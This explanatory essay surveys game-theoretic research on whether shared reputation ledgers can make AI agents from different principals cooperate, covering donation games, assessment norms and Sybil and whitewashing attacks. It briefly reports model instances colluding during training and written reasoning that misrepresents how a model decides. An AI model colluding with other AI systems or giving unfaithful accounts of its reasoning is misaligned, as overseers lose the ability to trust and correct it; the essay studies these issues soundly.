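# Can a reputation ledger lead AI agents to cooperate when some refuse to take part?

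## What is a reputation ledger for AI agents?

A reputation ledger is a shared record of agents' past behavior that others consult before deciding whether to help them. The agents here are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks, such as booking a flight or testing a program, in open-ended settings where they meet other agents, many of which work for somebody else.

Suppose agent B must test a large program before morning and has run out of computing time. Agent A, which works for a different company, runs some of the tests on its own quota. This costs A a dollar's worth of compute and saves B five dollars. B then signs a short statement that A helped it, called an acknowledgement, which goes into the ledger. A week later, A needs a document translated and asks agent C, which has never met A or B. C looks A up in the ledger, reads B's acknowledgement and decides whether to do the translation.

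A's favour to B brought C nothing, and C may never need anything from A. The usual explanation for why C would still help A is that C has a record too. If C helps, A can acknowledge it, and other agents will read that acknowledgement when C asks them for help. How far this explanation holds depends on many details, starting with what goes into the ledger.

### From an act of help to a decision

An acknowledgement must identify the agent that helped and the agent confirming the help, and state what the helper did and when. The confirmation matters most, because without the other agent's signature the helper could write its own acknowledgements. Agents already make similar claims about themselves under Agent2Agent, a Google protocol through which agents find and talk to one another. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its skills. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points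 out that these cards are self-claims and that it is unclear who vouches for them.

The description of the help matters because an agent's skill or goodwill in one kind of work is weak evidence of its skill or goodwill in another. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal for agents that write and review software, therefore ties each reputation to a context instead of giving an agent a single score. The date matters because agents change. A's operator may have replaced the underlying model since B signed. Some designs would record much more. The ledger in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would hold the outcome of each task, the resources the agent used and whether it kept to its constraints.

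After B writes the entry, it has to reach C. B can post it to a public log, where nobody can alter it, or give it to A to keep and show on request. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the second route. An issuer signs a credential, the holder stores it as proof of its track record, and a later partner checks the signature and trusts the credential only if it trusts the issuer. The choice of route matters little for acknowledgements, since A has every reason to show them, but it would matter a lot for records of refusal, which A would prefer not to show.

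An assessment rule turns an agent's recorded conduct into good or bad standing, and good standing entitles the agent to receive help. The simplest rule, one of several in *Indirect reciprocity with trinary reputations* (2012), gives a donor a plus for helping and a minus for refusing, whoever the recipient was. The scoring need not happen in the ledger. In *ERC-8004* (2025), a standard for agent registries, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis expected outside services to do it, so two readers of the same entries can reach different verdicts on A. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that the standard's contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026.

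Last, C reads the result and acts on it. The default norm is to help agents in good standing, and C follows it unless it has a reason not to. Researchers usually treat the rules for assessment and action together. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), for example, defines a social norm as an assessment rule combined with an action rule, which tells each player how to treat others given their reputations.

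### Why agents with different principals might need one

A principal is the person or organisation for which an agent acts. When A, B and C all belong to one company, the company can instruct them to help each other and read their logs to see whether they did. No one can do this when the agents belong to different companies. Tomašev and colleagues observe that when many users and organisations control the agents in a system, there may be no single party that sees the state of the whole system. De Rossi and colleagues start from the same problem, describing Agent2Agent as working inside organisational boundaries and assuming that the two agents trust each other.

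Shared goals can also lead agents to cooperate without a ledger, but agents with different principals often lack them. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two personal assistants may both try to book the same hotel room for the same night, each for its own user. Copies of one model may be different. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) discuss recent incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated during training runs, often in ways that lowered the individual instance's chance of success. They list several possible explanations, including that the models cared about the group's success and that near-duplicates coordinate easily, but they don't think the public evidence is conclusive. The incidents also show that people do not always want agents to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion as a separate failure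 mode, alongside miscoordination and conflict.

Shared infrastructure, unlike a tool inside one firm, depends on other organisations using it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, note that an identifier for an agent is useful only if other parties can recognise it, and that different organisations may adopt incompatible systems. If only one company in fifty consults a ledger, A has little reason to care what is in it.

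### The donation game

Game theorists use the donation game to study exchanges like the one between A and B. One agent, the donor, can give up an amount c so that another agent, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. In the exchange above, c = 1 and b = 5, so helping leaves the donor at −1 and the recipient at 5, a combined gain of 4. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls the game the standard benchmark for work on reputation, because it isolates the question of what an onlooker should conclude about a donor from a single act.

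Suppose A and B meet once, anonymously, with nobody watching. A's payoff is −1 if it helps B and 0 if it refuses. B has no move to make, so A refuses if it cares only about its own payoff.

Letting both agents give at the same time does not rescue them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), an experiment with agents that run on large language models, includes a game of this two-sided kind. With b = 5 and c = 1 the payoffs are:

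| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
| **A refuses** | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by refusing. A gets 5 instead of 4 if B doesn't refuse, and 0 instead of −1 if B does. B's position is the same, so both refuse and end with 0, although each could have had 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of how individually sensible choices can leave everyone worse off.

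The calculation changes if what A does today affects how others treat A later. In direct reciprocity, A helps B now and B helps A next time. This can sustain help between two firms whose agents deal with each other every day, but it does little for strangers. If a thousand agents pair off at random in every round, A has a one in 999 chance of meeting B again in the next round.

In indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps another later receives help from a third party. Agents help those who are known to have helped others, so an agent that wants help later has a reason to give it now. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) summarize the idea in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity*: "I help you and somebody else helps me." *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) stresses that this makes reputation indispensable, since the agents involved may never interact again. A third party can't rely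 on its own memory as a direct partner can, so it needs information about how the agent treated others.

Many models exclude direct reciprocity. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012), for instance, assumes an infinite population, so no pair meets twice. This isolates the effect of reputation, but it is an extreme case. Real agents will have some regular partners as well as strangers, so some of their cooperation would survive without a ledger.

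### What makes an agent accountable

A record can influence an agent only if the agent could lose something because of it. An agent is accountable in this sense if it has a lasting identity that others can link its conduct to, has a stake in future dealings under that identity, and acts differently because of that stake.

With software, it is hard to say what the identity should belong to, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) argues that there is currently no reliable way to tell such structurally identical agents apart, and proposes combining fingerprints of the algorithm and its behaviour with a cryptographic identity and a statement of who is liable. Chan and colleagues attach the identifier to the agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and interaction history. They do so because two instances of one model can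 behave differently and so may deserve different treatment. If a ledger kept one record per model, a single careless user could ruin the reputation of every other user's agent.

Several proposals would make such identities last. Tomašev and colleagues suggest decentralised identifiers, which an agent or its owner controls with cryptographic keys and can carry between platforms. The same technology also offers throwaway identifiers for agents that exist for one short task. These agents can sign messages, but they won't exist long enough for a bad record to affect them. Chan and colleagues add identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company as a licence plate links a car to its driver. The link need not be public, since an intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone has suffered harm. Chan and colleagues concede that even this arrangement reduces anonymity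 and could discourage whistleblowers, and they do not want identity binding used everywhere.

The stake can take more than one form. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) treats reputation as collateral, because it takes effort to build and misconduct destroys it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* would make reputation more valuable by giving trusted agents more freedom and subjecting the others to transaction caps and mandatory oversight. Both approaches assume that an agent cannot easily start again under a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) compares what an agent can gain by misbehaving with the reputation it would lose and the resources needed to build a new identity. It finds that reputation alone may fail to discipline an agent that can easily reset. Exclusion, legal liability and barriers to re-entry can restore some of the deterrence. Identity binding also helps, because the owner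 then has something at stake even if the agent does not.

A reputation ledger relies on agents considering what they would lose by having a bad reputation, but an agent may ignore this even when it has a lot to lose. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a donor running on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner did consider it. Before choosing to help, the donor wrote that refusing would gain it 1 immediately but give it a bad reputation, after which its payoff as a recipient would fall from 5 to 0 per round. However, Perrault and Wilder warn that a model's written reasoning is sometimes an unreliable guide to how it decides. They also found that changing a task's framing or the model's assigned role can dramatically change how current models behave, and they raise the possibility that an agent places no importance on the reputation of its own future continuations.

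### The agents in a mixed population

A participant is an agent that has a lasting identity in the ledger and uses other agents' records to decide whom to help. Most of the hard questions arise because a realistic population also includes agents that help everyone, agents that refuse everyone, and non-participating defectors. A non-participating defector has no record in the ledger, accepts help and gives none.

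Participants differ in how they treat an agent whose reputation is neither good nor bad. *Indirect reciprocity with trinary reputations* distinguishes generous discriminators, which help recipients with a good or neutral reputation, from rigorous ones, which help only those with a good reputation. If participants treat unlisted agents as neutral, a defector that refuses to take part gains 5 each time it asks a generous participant for help, and never gives up 1 to help others. Rigorous participants would give it nothing, but they would also refuse to help an honest newcomer.

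One can infer very little about an agent from a missing record. The agent may be new, its owner may object to registration on privacy grounds, or it may freely help others through channels the ledger does not cover. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a course for researchers, suggests that agents could enforce norms by avoiding others that lack a verifiable ID. Tomašev and colleagues mention that regulators might even outlaw transactions with unregistered agents. Both measures would press defectors to register, but they would penalize harmless unregistered agents just as much.

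Unlike agents that refuse to take part, attackers join the ledger and corrupt its record. In a Sybil attack, one controller creates many identities to manufacture reputation or influence. Chan and colleagues cite a man who generated music synthetically, set up many fake accounts to stream it, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. In a reputation ledger, the fake accounts would sign acknowledgements for one another. An attacker can also drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. C can see that a non-participating defector has no entries, but a successful attacker looks like a participant in good standing. A mark of trust may even attract the agents that deserve it least. Chan and colleagues report evidence that websites with a privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

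Even if a ledger makes cooperation more likely, it does not guarantee cooperation in every population. In the donation game, agent A may meet only agents that never help anyone. The ledger may be complete, accurate and free to read, but A still loses 1 each time it helps and gets nothing back, so A does best to refuse. A guarantee could hold only under certain conditions, such as a minimum number of agents that read the record and act on it.

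The weaker claim could also be false, because an agent that used to help every stranger may begin to turn away those without a record once it can look them up. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes a related complaint, that having to establish a reputation often favours incumbents. Testing the weaker claim requires comparing similar populations with and without a ledger, or working out what an acknowledgement is worth to the agent that earns it. For A, the extra help that today's acknowledgement brings later must be worth more than the 1 it gives up now.

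## When does it pay an agent to help if its help is recorded?

The cost of helping is certain, but the reward depends on who later reads the acknowledgement.

### Nowak and Sigmund's condition

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population with two kinds of agent. Discriminators help recipients that gave help the last time they were asked, and defectors help nobody. A discriminator knows what a given recipient last did with probability q, and it helps if it doesn't know. Discriminators can hold out against defectors only if

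q > c/b.

Suppose everyone except A is a discriminator. If A refuses to help B, it saves c. The next time A needs help, the agent it asks will know about the refusal with probability q, in which case A loses b. A therefore loses q × b on average by refusing, and does better to help if this is more than c. If c is 1 and b is 5, A does better to help only if the others know its last act more than 20% of the time.

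The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals help relatives if their relatedness exceeds c/b. Indirect reciprocity replaces relatedness with how well others know the agent.

A must also expect to need help again. Nowak and Sigmund find that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). This threshold rises as A gains less from each exchange. With c = 1 and q = 0.8, it is 1.7 rounds if b = 5, 4.3 if b = 2 and 11 if b = 1.5.

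### Adding participation, acknowledgements and delay

Nowak and Sigmund's condition leaves out several things that can go wrong with a real ledger. B may forget to acknowledge A's help, and many of the agents A meets later may never consult the ledger at all. Suppose that in each round every agent is once a possible donor and once a possible recipient, and that a missing acknowledgement costs an agent one round of help from participants who see its record. A's choice then works out as follows:

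1. Helping B costs A an amount c now.
2. B acknowledges the help with probability a. If A refuses, there is no acknowledgement.
3. In the next round, A asks another agent for help. With probability p, this agent is a participant. Other agents help or refuse regardless of records, so A's choice today makes no difference to them.
4. The participant sees A's record with probability q. If it doesn't see the record, it can't treat A differently for having helped B.
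5. A participant that sees the acknowledgement gives A help worth b. If it sees that the acknowledgement is missing, it refuses.
6. A gives the next round a weight of δ compared with this one, either because it prefers earlier payoffs or because it may no longer be running.

Helping B therefore brings A an average of δ × a × p × q × b in later help, and it pays if

c ≤ δ × a × p × q × b.

If every agent participates, B always acknowledges help and A values the next round as much as this one, then p, a and δ all equal 1 and the condition becomes c ≤ q × b. This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition, except that theirs excludes the case c = q × b, in which A is indifferent.

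In this formula, b is the value to A of the help it later receives. B's gain from A's help determines whether the exchange is worthwhile overall, but it is not part of A's calculation. If helping B uses a dollar of A's computing time and saves B five dollars, but the translation A wants next week would save A only 50 cents, A does best to refuse. The p in the formula is the share of participants among the agents A will later ask for help, which may differ from their share of all agents.

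The derivation also assumes that A keeps its good standing when it refuses to help an agent in bad standing. Image scoring, the rule in Nowak and Sigmund's model, counts such refusals against A. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* notes that cooperation under this rule becomes unstable once agents make errors.

### How many participants are enough?

If c = 1, δ = 0.9, q = 0.8 and a = 0.9, the product of δ, q and a is 0.648, so helping is worthwhile if p is at least 1/(0.648 × b). If b = 5, about 31% of agents must be participants. If b = 2, the share rises to about 77%. If b = 1.5, the formula gives 103%, so no share is enough. Even when everyone participates, the benefit of help, b, must be at least 1.54 times c.

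*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* has a similar formula for errors. For one strict norm, it multiplies three factors, each of which shrinks as one kind of mistake becomes more common: an onlooker mistakes refusing for helping, an agent fails to help when it meant to, or the community assigns the wrong reputation. Wrong assignments count double because they deny good standing to some agents that helped and grant it to some that refused. If each mistake happens 10% of the time, b must again be more than 1.54 times c. The match with the figure above is a coincidence, but in both cases several small error rates combine to have a large effect.

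The table gives the share of participants needed in the example, and what it would become if one of the other terms were perfect.

| Value of help | As in the example | Every record seen (q = 1) | All help acknowledged (a = 1) | Next round counts in full (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 5 | 31% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| b = 2 | 77% | 62% | 69% | 69% |
| b = 1.5 | No share is enough | 82% | 93% | 93% |

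Because the terms are multiplied together, raising any one of them by 10% has the same effect. In this example, visibility has the most room to rise, so improving it can help the most.

Visibility is a serious problem when agents learn about each other only by watching. In simulations by Nowak and Sigmund, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, so the fraction of agents who saw it shrank as the population grew. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average when it had 20 members, but only 47% when it had 50 and 18% when it had 100. A public ledger removes this limit because every agent can read every entry, but q will still be low if agents skip the lookup to save time.

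Acknowledgements matter most where signing takes effort. B has already received help when it has to sign, so it gains little by signing. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024) studies a related problem, in which an encounter sometimes updates the recipient's reputation instead of the donor's. If 90% of updates concern the donor, conditional cooperation is stable only when the recipient gains at least 1.11 times what the donor gives up. If half do, the recipient must gain at least twice what the donor gives up.

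Agents that won't last long have less reason to help, because they have fewer future dealings in which a good record could benefit them. With b = 5, lowering δ to 0.5 raises the share of agents that must participate from 31% to 56%. Below δ = 0.28, even full participation isn't enough, and δ is zero for an agent that exists for a single task.

Better records can't make up for very low participation. If one agent in five participates and b = 5, then even with a ledger that recorded every act and showed it to everyone, A would get back only 0.9 for every 1 it gave up to help. A would gain from helping only if more agents participated or help were more valuable. The value of help is the only term with no upper limit. If b = 20, as when a few seconds of one agent's time save another agent hours, it is enough for about 8% of agents to participate.

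### Longer penalties

A ledger could also withhold help for more than one round after a missing acknowledgement. Suppose each penalty lasts three rounds, and an agent that misses several acknowledgements serves the penalties one after another. For an agent with a clean record, the share of agents that must participate to make helping worthwhile falls to about 12% if b = 5 and 29% if b = 2. Helping becomes worthwhile even at b = 1.5, if about 39% participate. An agent already serving a penalty has somewhat less reason to help, since any further penalty begins later.

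However, a refusal looks the same in the ledger as help that B forgot to acknowledge. In the example, an agent that always helps still goes unacknowledged one time in ten. It is in bad standing 10% of the time under a one-round penalty and 30% of the time under a three-round penalty. Under a ten-round penalty, it would collect penalties as fast as it served them and would almost never be in good standing. Long penalties are therefore practical only when acknowledgements are reliable.

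*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* shows how recovery affects the value of a good reputation. In its model, an agent is randomly a donor or a recipient, so on average it is a recipient once between turns as a donor. If its reputation depends only on how it last acted as a donor, a good reputation is worth one extra benefit b, as in the derivation above. If a single act of help clears a bad reputation only half the time, a good reputation is worth 2b when errors are very rare. If agents can recover without helping anyone, a good reputation is worth only b − c, because an agent with a bad reputation saves the cost c of helping. In that case, cooperation requires b > 2c.

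*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) describes a trade-off between a norm's stability and its robustness to errors. For a norm that corrects errors quickly to be stable, the benefit of receiving help must be larger relative to what the helper gives up.

Another way to limit the damage is to punish only some failures. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, study exchanges that sometimes fail even when both partners do their part. Each agent sees whether its partner's past exchanges succeeded, but not who was to blame for the failures. They find that, among equilibria in which partners never settle for an outcome that is worse for both, the best rule punishes a failure only with some probability. This still deters defection but spares some of the agents that were merely unlucky.

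Fudenberg and Wolitzky's results suggest that a ledger should record who helped whom, not just whether an exchange went well. With the payoffs of the two-sided donation game and b = 5, their formula allows cooperation only if at least 64% of good-faith exchanges succeed. With b = 2, any chance of failure rules out cooperation. An acknowledgement from B names A as the helper, so a later failure by B need not damage A's record. The models differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but blaming both partners for each failure clearly makes cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Wolitzky also find that community enforcement loses its value faster than a fixed partnership does as failures become more common or defection more tempting. A ledger would therefore suit small favours better than exchanges in which an agent could gain a lot by cheating.

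### Why everyone may still refuse

If A expects all the others to refuse whatever the records show, it does best to refuse too. The same is true of every other agent, so universal refusal is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own behavior alone. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* confirms that universal refusal is also evolutionarily stable, because a good reputation brings no benefit when nobody helps.

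The p in the condition must therefore count only agents that will act on the records. If A expects 40% of agents to do so, helping brings it 1.30, so it helps. If it expects 20%, helping brings it 0.65, so it refuses. Only A's expectation differs between the two cases, and either expectation can be self-fulfilling. The condition establishes that cooperation is possible, but we can't use it to predict whether a population will cooperate.

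In Nowak and Sigmund's model, discriminators take over if their starting share of the population is above a threshold, and defectors take over if it is below. Cooperation can also collapse after it is established. Agents that help everyone do as well as discriminators when there are no defectors, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once the share of discriminators falls below c(2 − w)/(bwq), where w is the chance of another round, defectors can invade. With b = 5, q = 0.8 and w = 0.9, this share is 31%. In long simulations, the population kept cycling between cooperation and defection. Something similar could happen with AI agents if their operators switched off the lookups after a long period without trouble.

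More detailed records don't remove the equilibrium in which every agent defects. In *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018), agents see a sample of their partner's past actions before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that equilibrium exists however large the sample is.

Whether a cooperative equilibrium also exists depends on when defection is most tempting. If one agent's work is enough to finish a shared task, an agent gains most by shirking when its partner is working. In such games, Heller and Mohlin find that universal defection is the only equilibrium when agents see only their partner's past actions and a small share of the population follows fixed strategies. If defection is more tempting against a partner that defects, cooperation can survive as long as agents see at least two past actions. The donation game lies on the boundary between these two cases, because refusing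 saves c whatever the partner does. Real tasks will often fall on one side or the other, so an agent's reason to help may be weaker or stronger than the condition above implies.

### Cooperation among strangers without a ledger

Economists had already shown that strangers can sometimes enforce cooperation without a shared record. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) considers a community in which each agent knows only what has happened to it. Everyone starts by cooperating, but an agent that defects or meets a defector then defects against everyone it meets. Defection therefore spreads through the population until it reaches the agent that started it. If agents care enough about the future, this threat can deter them all from defecting.

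The threat takes effect slowly. The number of agents that have switched to defecting can at most double each round, so in a population of a thousand, defection takes at least nine rounds to reach half of them. With δ = 0.9, a loss nine rounds away counts for only 39% of its size. By then, hundreds of agents that did nothing wrong are also being refused help.

An agent may not even benefit from carrying out the threat. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that an agent that has just met its first defector might prefer to go on cooperating, because this slows the spread of defection. Kandori's solution works if an agent loses a lot by cooperating with a defector, but that loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows. A single defection by mistake also eventually destroys all cooperation.

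Ellison's 1994 paper made the punishment milder. In the version that Pei presents first, all agents see the same random number at the end of each round, and for some values everyone returns to cooperation. The chance of this amnesty can be set so that agents still lose by defecting first, but no longer gain by continuing to cooperate once defection has begun to spread. This works for any Prisoner's Dilemma if agents are patient enough, and Ellison showed that it can also work without the random number. With the random number, cooperation also survives occasional mistakes.

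Agents that always defect are a harder problem, because they restart the contagion after every amnesty. Pei points out that an agent that believes there are many such agents may see no reason to resume cooperating. Heller and Mohlin show that even a small share of agents with fixed strategies can destroy equilibria based on contagion. They consider this a likely reason people in experiments don't behave as contagion models predict.

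Kandori's other main result is closer to a reputation ledger. Each agent carries a label that the community updates based on its behavior. Agents that are patient enough can then sustain any outcome that benefits all of them. With labels, agents can refuse a defector from the next round on and keep helping everyone else. A few permanent defectors reduce p only slightly in the incentive condition. This works only if the labels distinguish an agent that refuses a defector from one that refuses an agent in good standing.

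## How should a refusal to help be judged?

Suppose the ledger shows that agent D has refused every agent that asked it for help. D now asks C for help, and C refuses because D is in bad standing. If the ledger only counts how often each agent has helped and refused, C's record now looks a little more like D's. An agent that later reads C's record can't tell that C refused a defector, and may refuse C too.

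### Why image scoring gives no reason to refuse defectors

Image scoring, the rule in Nowak and Sigmund's model, has this flaw, because it ignores who the recipient was.

In the earlier example with b = 5 and c = 1, an acknowledgement brings A later help worth 1.30 on average if 40% of agents are participants. A therefore gains 0.30 by helping either B or D, as long as D signs the acknowledgement, so it should help both. If only 20% are participants, A should refuse both. Helping B and refusing D would be as good as A's other options only if the acknowledgement were worth exactly 1, in which case all the options would be equally good. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) conclude in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* that agents never have a strict incentive to follow an image-scoring strategy.

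If every participant helped D, records would no longer affect who receives help. Agents would then lose nothing by refusing, so the reason to help B would disappear too.

Among participants that refuse defectors out of habit, one mistake can still set off a chain of refusals. Suppose A tries to help B but its connection fails. C sees a refusal on A's record and refuses A. E then sees a refusal on C's record and refuses C, and so on, even though each agent that refused was following the rule.

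### Rules that consider the recipient's standing

Under a rule called simple standing, an agent falls into bad standing only if it refuses to help a recipient in good standing. A stricter rule, stern judging, also puts an agent in bad standing for helping a recipient in bad standing. The table follows the definitions in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024).

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
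|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a recipient in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a recipient in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a recipient in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a recipient in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

The rules differ only when the recipient is in bad standing, which *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (2020) identifies as the hard case. C has a reason to refuse D under both rules. Under simple standing, C stays in good standing whatever it does, so it refuses and saves 1. Under stern judging, it would lose both the 1 and its good standing by helping. Both rules stop the chain that began with A's failed connection. C refuses A but stays in good standing, and A regains its standing by helping the next agent that has good standing.

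An agent that helps everyone without checking the ledger keeps its good standing under simple standing, but under stern judging it loses that standing as soon as it helps a defector. Stern judging therefore gives agents a reason to check the ledger, but it also penalizes generosity. For example, if participants treated unlisted agents as in bad standing, an agent that helped an honest newcomer would lose its good standing.

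Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, let social norms evolve in a model with selection among both groups and individuals, and stern judging emerged. They stress that the rule is unambiguous and that it offsets unfailing punishment with prompt forgiveness. According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021), most researchers agree that stern judging produces the most cooperation of the rules that consider the recipient's standing, with simple standing close behind. Image scoring and shunning generally can't support cooperation rates above 50%. Under shunning, a donor who deals with a recipient in bad standing ends up in bad standing too, whether the donor helps or refuses.

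Software agents that learn by trial and error show a similar pattern. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 500 such agents that met at random, saw each other's standing and played a Prisoner's Dilemma. They learned to cooperate selectively under stern judging and simple standing, but to defect against everyone under image scoring and shunning. Even the successful rules needed a critical mass of agents that had learned to discriminate, though stern judging needed fewer than simple standing. The learning algorithm strongly affected whether the population reached that critical mass. The simulation favors reputation in one respect, because a central system judged every agent and none could stay outside it.

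Under both simple standing and stern judging, a defector can regain good standing by refusing to help another agent in bad standing. If 30% of the agents that ask it for help are in bad standing, it will be in good standing 30% of the time without ever having helped anyone. This matters little when defectors are rare, but it could matter a lot in a mixed population.

*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) closes the loophole with a norm called "Staying", under which a donor's standing doesn't change when the recipient is in bad standing. C can refuse D and remain in good standing, while D can recover only by helping an agent in good standing. The rule would also be easy to implement, because a ledger could ignore every request from an agent in bad standing.

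### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for successful rules more systematically. They let the assessment depend on the donor's standing as well as on its action and the recipient's standing. Each of these three factors has two possible values, giving eight cases. An assessment rule labels the donor good or bad in each case, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Eight of these rules, which Ohtsuki and Iwasa called the leading eight, robustly support cooperation.

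As Wei, Wang and colleagues set out in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), the leading eight agree on the following points:

- Any donor that helps a recipient in good standing is in good standing afterwards.
- Any donor that refuses a recipient in good standing is in bad standing afterwards.
- A donor in good standing stays in good standing if it refuses a recipient in bad standing.

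Since the first two points apply to donors of either standing, the three points fix the judgment in five of the eight cases. The other three can be judged either way, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. These include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring, which violates the last point. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* later derived the same eight rules analytically, as part of a full account of which norms are stable when everyone shares the same assessments.

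To apply any of these rules, a reader needs to know the recipient's standing at the time of the request. If D has reformed since C refused it, D's current standing would make C's refusal look unjustified. But D's standing at the time depended on which agents D had refused and on their standing, which in turn depended on earlier exchanges. Clark and colleagues (2020) object that many groups can't trace this chain without central record-keeping. A ledger with dated entries could trace it, or the ledger could store the recipient's standing with each entry, so the objection has more force against gossip than against a well-designed ledger. Both methods require the ledger to record refusals, which a ledger made up only of acknowledgements does not.

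### What a record of an agent's own actions can support

Many reputation systems leave out the recipient's standing. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) gives the examples of eBay and Amazon Marketplace, where users learn nothing about how their partner's earlier partners behaved. Such a record is first-order, meaning it depends only on the agent's own actions. Higher-order records add context, such as the partner's actions or standing.

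Clark and colleagues show that first-order records can't give agents a strict incentive to cooperate in the two-sided donation game. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Refusing saves A the same amount, c, whether its partner helps or refuses.
2. Refusing also does the same damage to A's record whoever the partner is.
3. If A strictly prefers to help one partner, it therefore prefers to help every partner. If it strictly prefers to refuse one, it prefers to refuse them all.
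4. The same is true of every other agent, so no agent treats A any better for having a good record.
5. A then gains nothing from a good record and does best to refuse.

Step 1 does not hold in every Prisoner's Dilemma. If mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1 and mutual defection a payoff of 0, an agent gains some amount g by defecting against a partner that cooperates, and saves some amount l by defecting against a partner that defects. In the donation game, both equal c/(b − c), which is 0.25 if b = 5 and c = 1. In other games, l is larger than g. Clark and colleagues (2020) give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is much less risky for each animal when the others join in. An agent in such a game can prefer to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, even though either defection harms its record equally.

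Heller and Mohlin's results also depend on the difference between g and l. When l is larger than g, cooperation can survive if agents cooperate after seeing no defections and defect after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, some agents must defect and others cooperate. If none defected after seeing one, an agent could defect occasionally without being punished. If all did, each defection would cause more than one further defection on average, because several later partners would see it.

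In the donation game, which is the boundary case, Heller and Mohlin find that many different strategies can still support cooperation as an equilibrium. The only evolutionarily stable outcome, however, is universal defection. If a small group of agents in a cooperative equilibrium switched to another strategy, they would not necessarily do worse than the rest.

Takahashi's *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (2010) describes an equilibrium in which agents cooperate even though they are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Suppose b = 5, c = 1, everyone sees the records and the next round counts in full. If a refusal lowers A's chance of receiving help in the next round by exactly 20 percentage points, A saves 1 now and expects to lose 0.2 × 5 = 1 later. Because A does equally well either way, it is willing to treat others however the equilibrium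 requires, including helping agents with good records more often. Takahashi finds that this also works in finite populations and when some actions or records contain errors.

Participants follow the default norm unless they have a reason not to, so an operator could program its agent to follow it whenever the agent is indifferent. But A is indifferent only if the drop in help equals c/b, which is 20 points when b = 5 and 50 points when b = 2. Real favors vary in cost and value, so agents would rarely be exactly indifferent.

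Another approach, from the 2020 paper by Clark and colleagues, is to make an agent's record permanently bad once its defections reach a threshold. Two agents cooperate if both have good records and defect otherwise. If the threshold is too low, errors eventually give almost every long-lived agent a bad record, and if it is too high, an agent with a clean record can defect many times before its record turns bad. A suitable threshold exists only if g is less than l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, at most about 71% of agents cooperate when agents live long and errors are rare. The donation game never meets the condition because its g equals its l.

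Showing people each other's records may not improve cooperation by itself either. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) drew this conclusion in *Observability of Partners’ Past Play and Cooperation* from an experiment in which people played for money. They estimated that some players always defected.

### What context should a ledger add?

In the two-sided game, recording what the partner did can be enough. In Clark and colleagues' 2021 paper, two agents cooperate if both are in good standing and defect otherwise. When C meets D, both defect, and the ledger doesn't count this against C. An agent loses its good standing whenever one of the pair cooperates and the other defects. This rule supports cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma if agents live long and errors are rare. It would not work for one-sided favors, because when D asks C for help, D has no move to record. The ledger would have to record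 D's standing instead.

Heller and Mohlin are less optimistic about recording both partners' actions. In their model, agents see only a sample of past exchanges, and a few agents follow fixed strategies. Cooperation then survives only if an agent's gain from defecting is less than half of its cooperating partner's loss, which in the donation game means b > 2c. This result is probably more relevant to a mixed population, because some of its agents always ignore the records.

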